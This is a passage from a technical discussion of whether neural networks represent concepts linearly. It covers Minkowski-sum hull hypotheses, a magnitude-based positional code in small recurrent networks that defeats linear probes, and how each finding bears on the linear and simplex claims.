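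Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between patch activations quickly leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay close to it. They count this as support for the hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The finding fits the hypothesis only if real activations fill a small part of the sum, for example because each one uses only a few of the hulls.

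The argument from attention also has a gap. An attention head averages vectors from the image itself, so the hulls change from one image to the next, but the hypothesis requires a fixed set.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations alone do not determine the hulls. For example, a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, but one can split the horizontal segment into two shorter ones in infinitely many ways. Recovering the hulls would require other information, such as the outputs of individual heads. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis and do not claim that their results contradict the linear hypothesis.

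### When size encodes position

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that linear probes cannot decode. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. These networks process a sequence one token at a time and keep a single memory vector. The token at each position is a categorical concept with 30 values.

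The smallest networks stored all positions in the same directions but at different sizes. A simplified version needs only one dimension. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and multiply the tokens in positions one, two and three by 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence ABB becomes $1-0.4-0.16=0.44$. To read it back:

1. The number is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56.
2. This is negative, so the second token is B. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16.
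3. This is negative too, so the third token is B.

If we sort the eight possible sequences by their stored number, their second tokens are B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A. No threshold separates the As from the Bs, so a linear probe cannot reliably read the second token.

The mean for sequences with A in second place still differs from the mean for those with B (0.4 and −0.4), so the second token has a difference subspace, which it shares with the other two tokens. Replacing the projection onto this subspace would replace the entire sequence. Because the code is perfectly additive, adding 0.8 changes the second token from B to A in every sequence and leaves the others alone, even though the concepts are not orthogonal.

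Csordás and colleagues tested real networks of different sizes in three ways. They replaced the values in a separate linear subspace for each position, added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position, and trained a linear probe to read the whole sequence. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Memory dimensions | Replace a linear subspace | Add a scaled difference | Linear probe |
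|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 83 | 1 |
| 64 | 0 | 87 | 1 |
| 128 | 1 | 89 | 31 |
| 256 | 18 | 91 | 89 |
| 512 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 94 | 99 |

The probe scored 1% in the smallest networks, below the 3% chance of guessing a single token, so the score evidently counts only sequences that are entirely correct. A linear probe might still read individual tokens, especially the one stored at the largest scale. Adding a scaled difference also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate linear subspace for each position, so the success of that edit alone does not show which encoding a network uses.

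Lack of space doesn't fully explain the result. Linear codes can be more compact than nine full simplices with 30 corners each, which would need 261 dimensions. When the researchers trained 64-dimensional networks without feeding each output token back in as the next input, a linear probe read 89% of sequences. With the magnitude code, the network needs that feedback to identify which token to subtract next.

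This is a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every concept linearly, but a narrow one. The code suits tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether it occurs in transformers.

### Which claim each case contradicts

Only the magnitude code is inconsistent with linear decodability. It can still be consistent with the simplex, because 30 token vectors can form a simplex in 48 or 64 dimensions and keep that shape at every scale. The class means of a concept can therefore form a perfect simplex even when a linear probe cannot reliably decode the concept from individual activations.

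A flat circle of weekdays conflicts only with the claim that categories form a simplex. If weekdays also differ along the other four dimensions, there is no conflict, because they form a simplex with unequal distances between its corners. Minkowski sums also allow shapes other than simplices and are compatible with linear probes.

The mixture of factor analyzers and the speaker identity results, in which new speakers added new directions, challenge only the idea of one subspace for all contexts. But a mixture can describe any set of activations, including one that a single global subspace would describe equally well. To show that a concept needs local subspaces, researchers would have to find that a single subspace estimated from varied contexts still fails on new ones. The weekday differences in web text largely pass this test.
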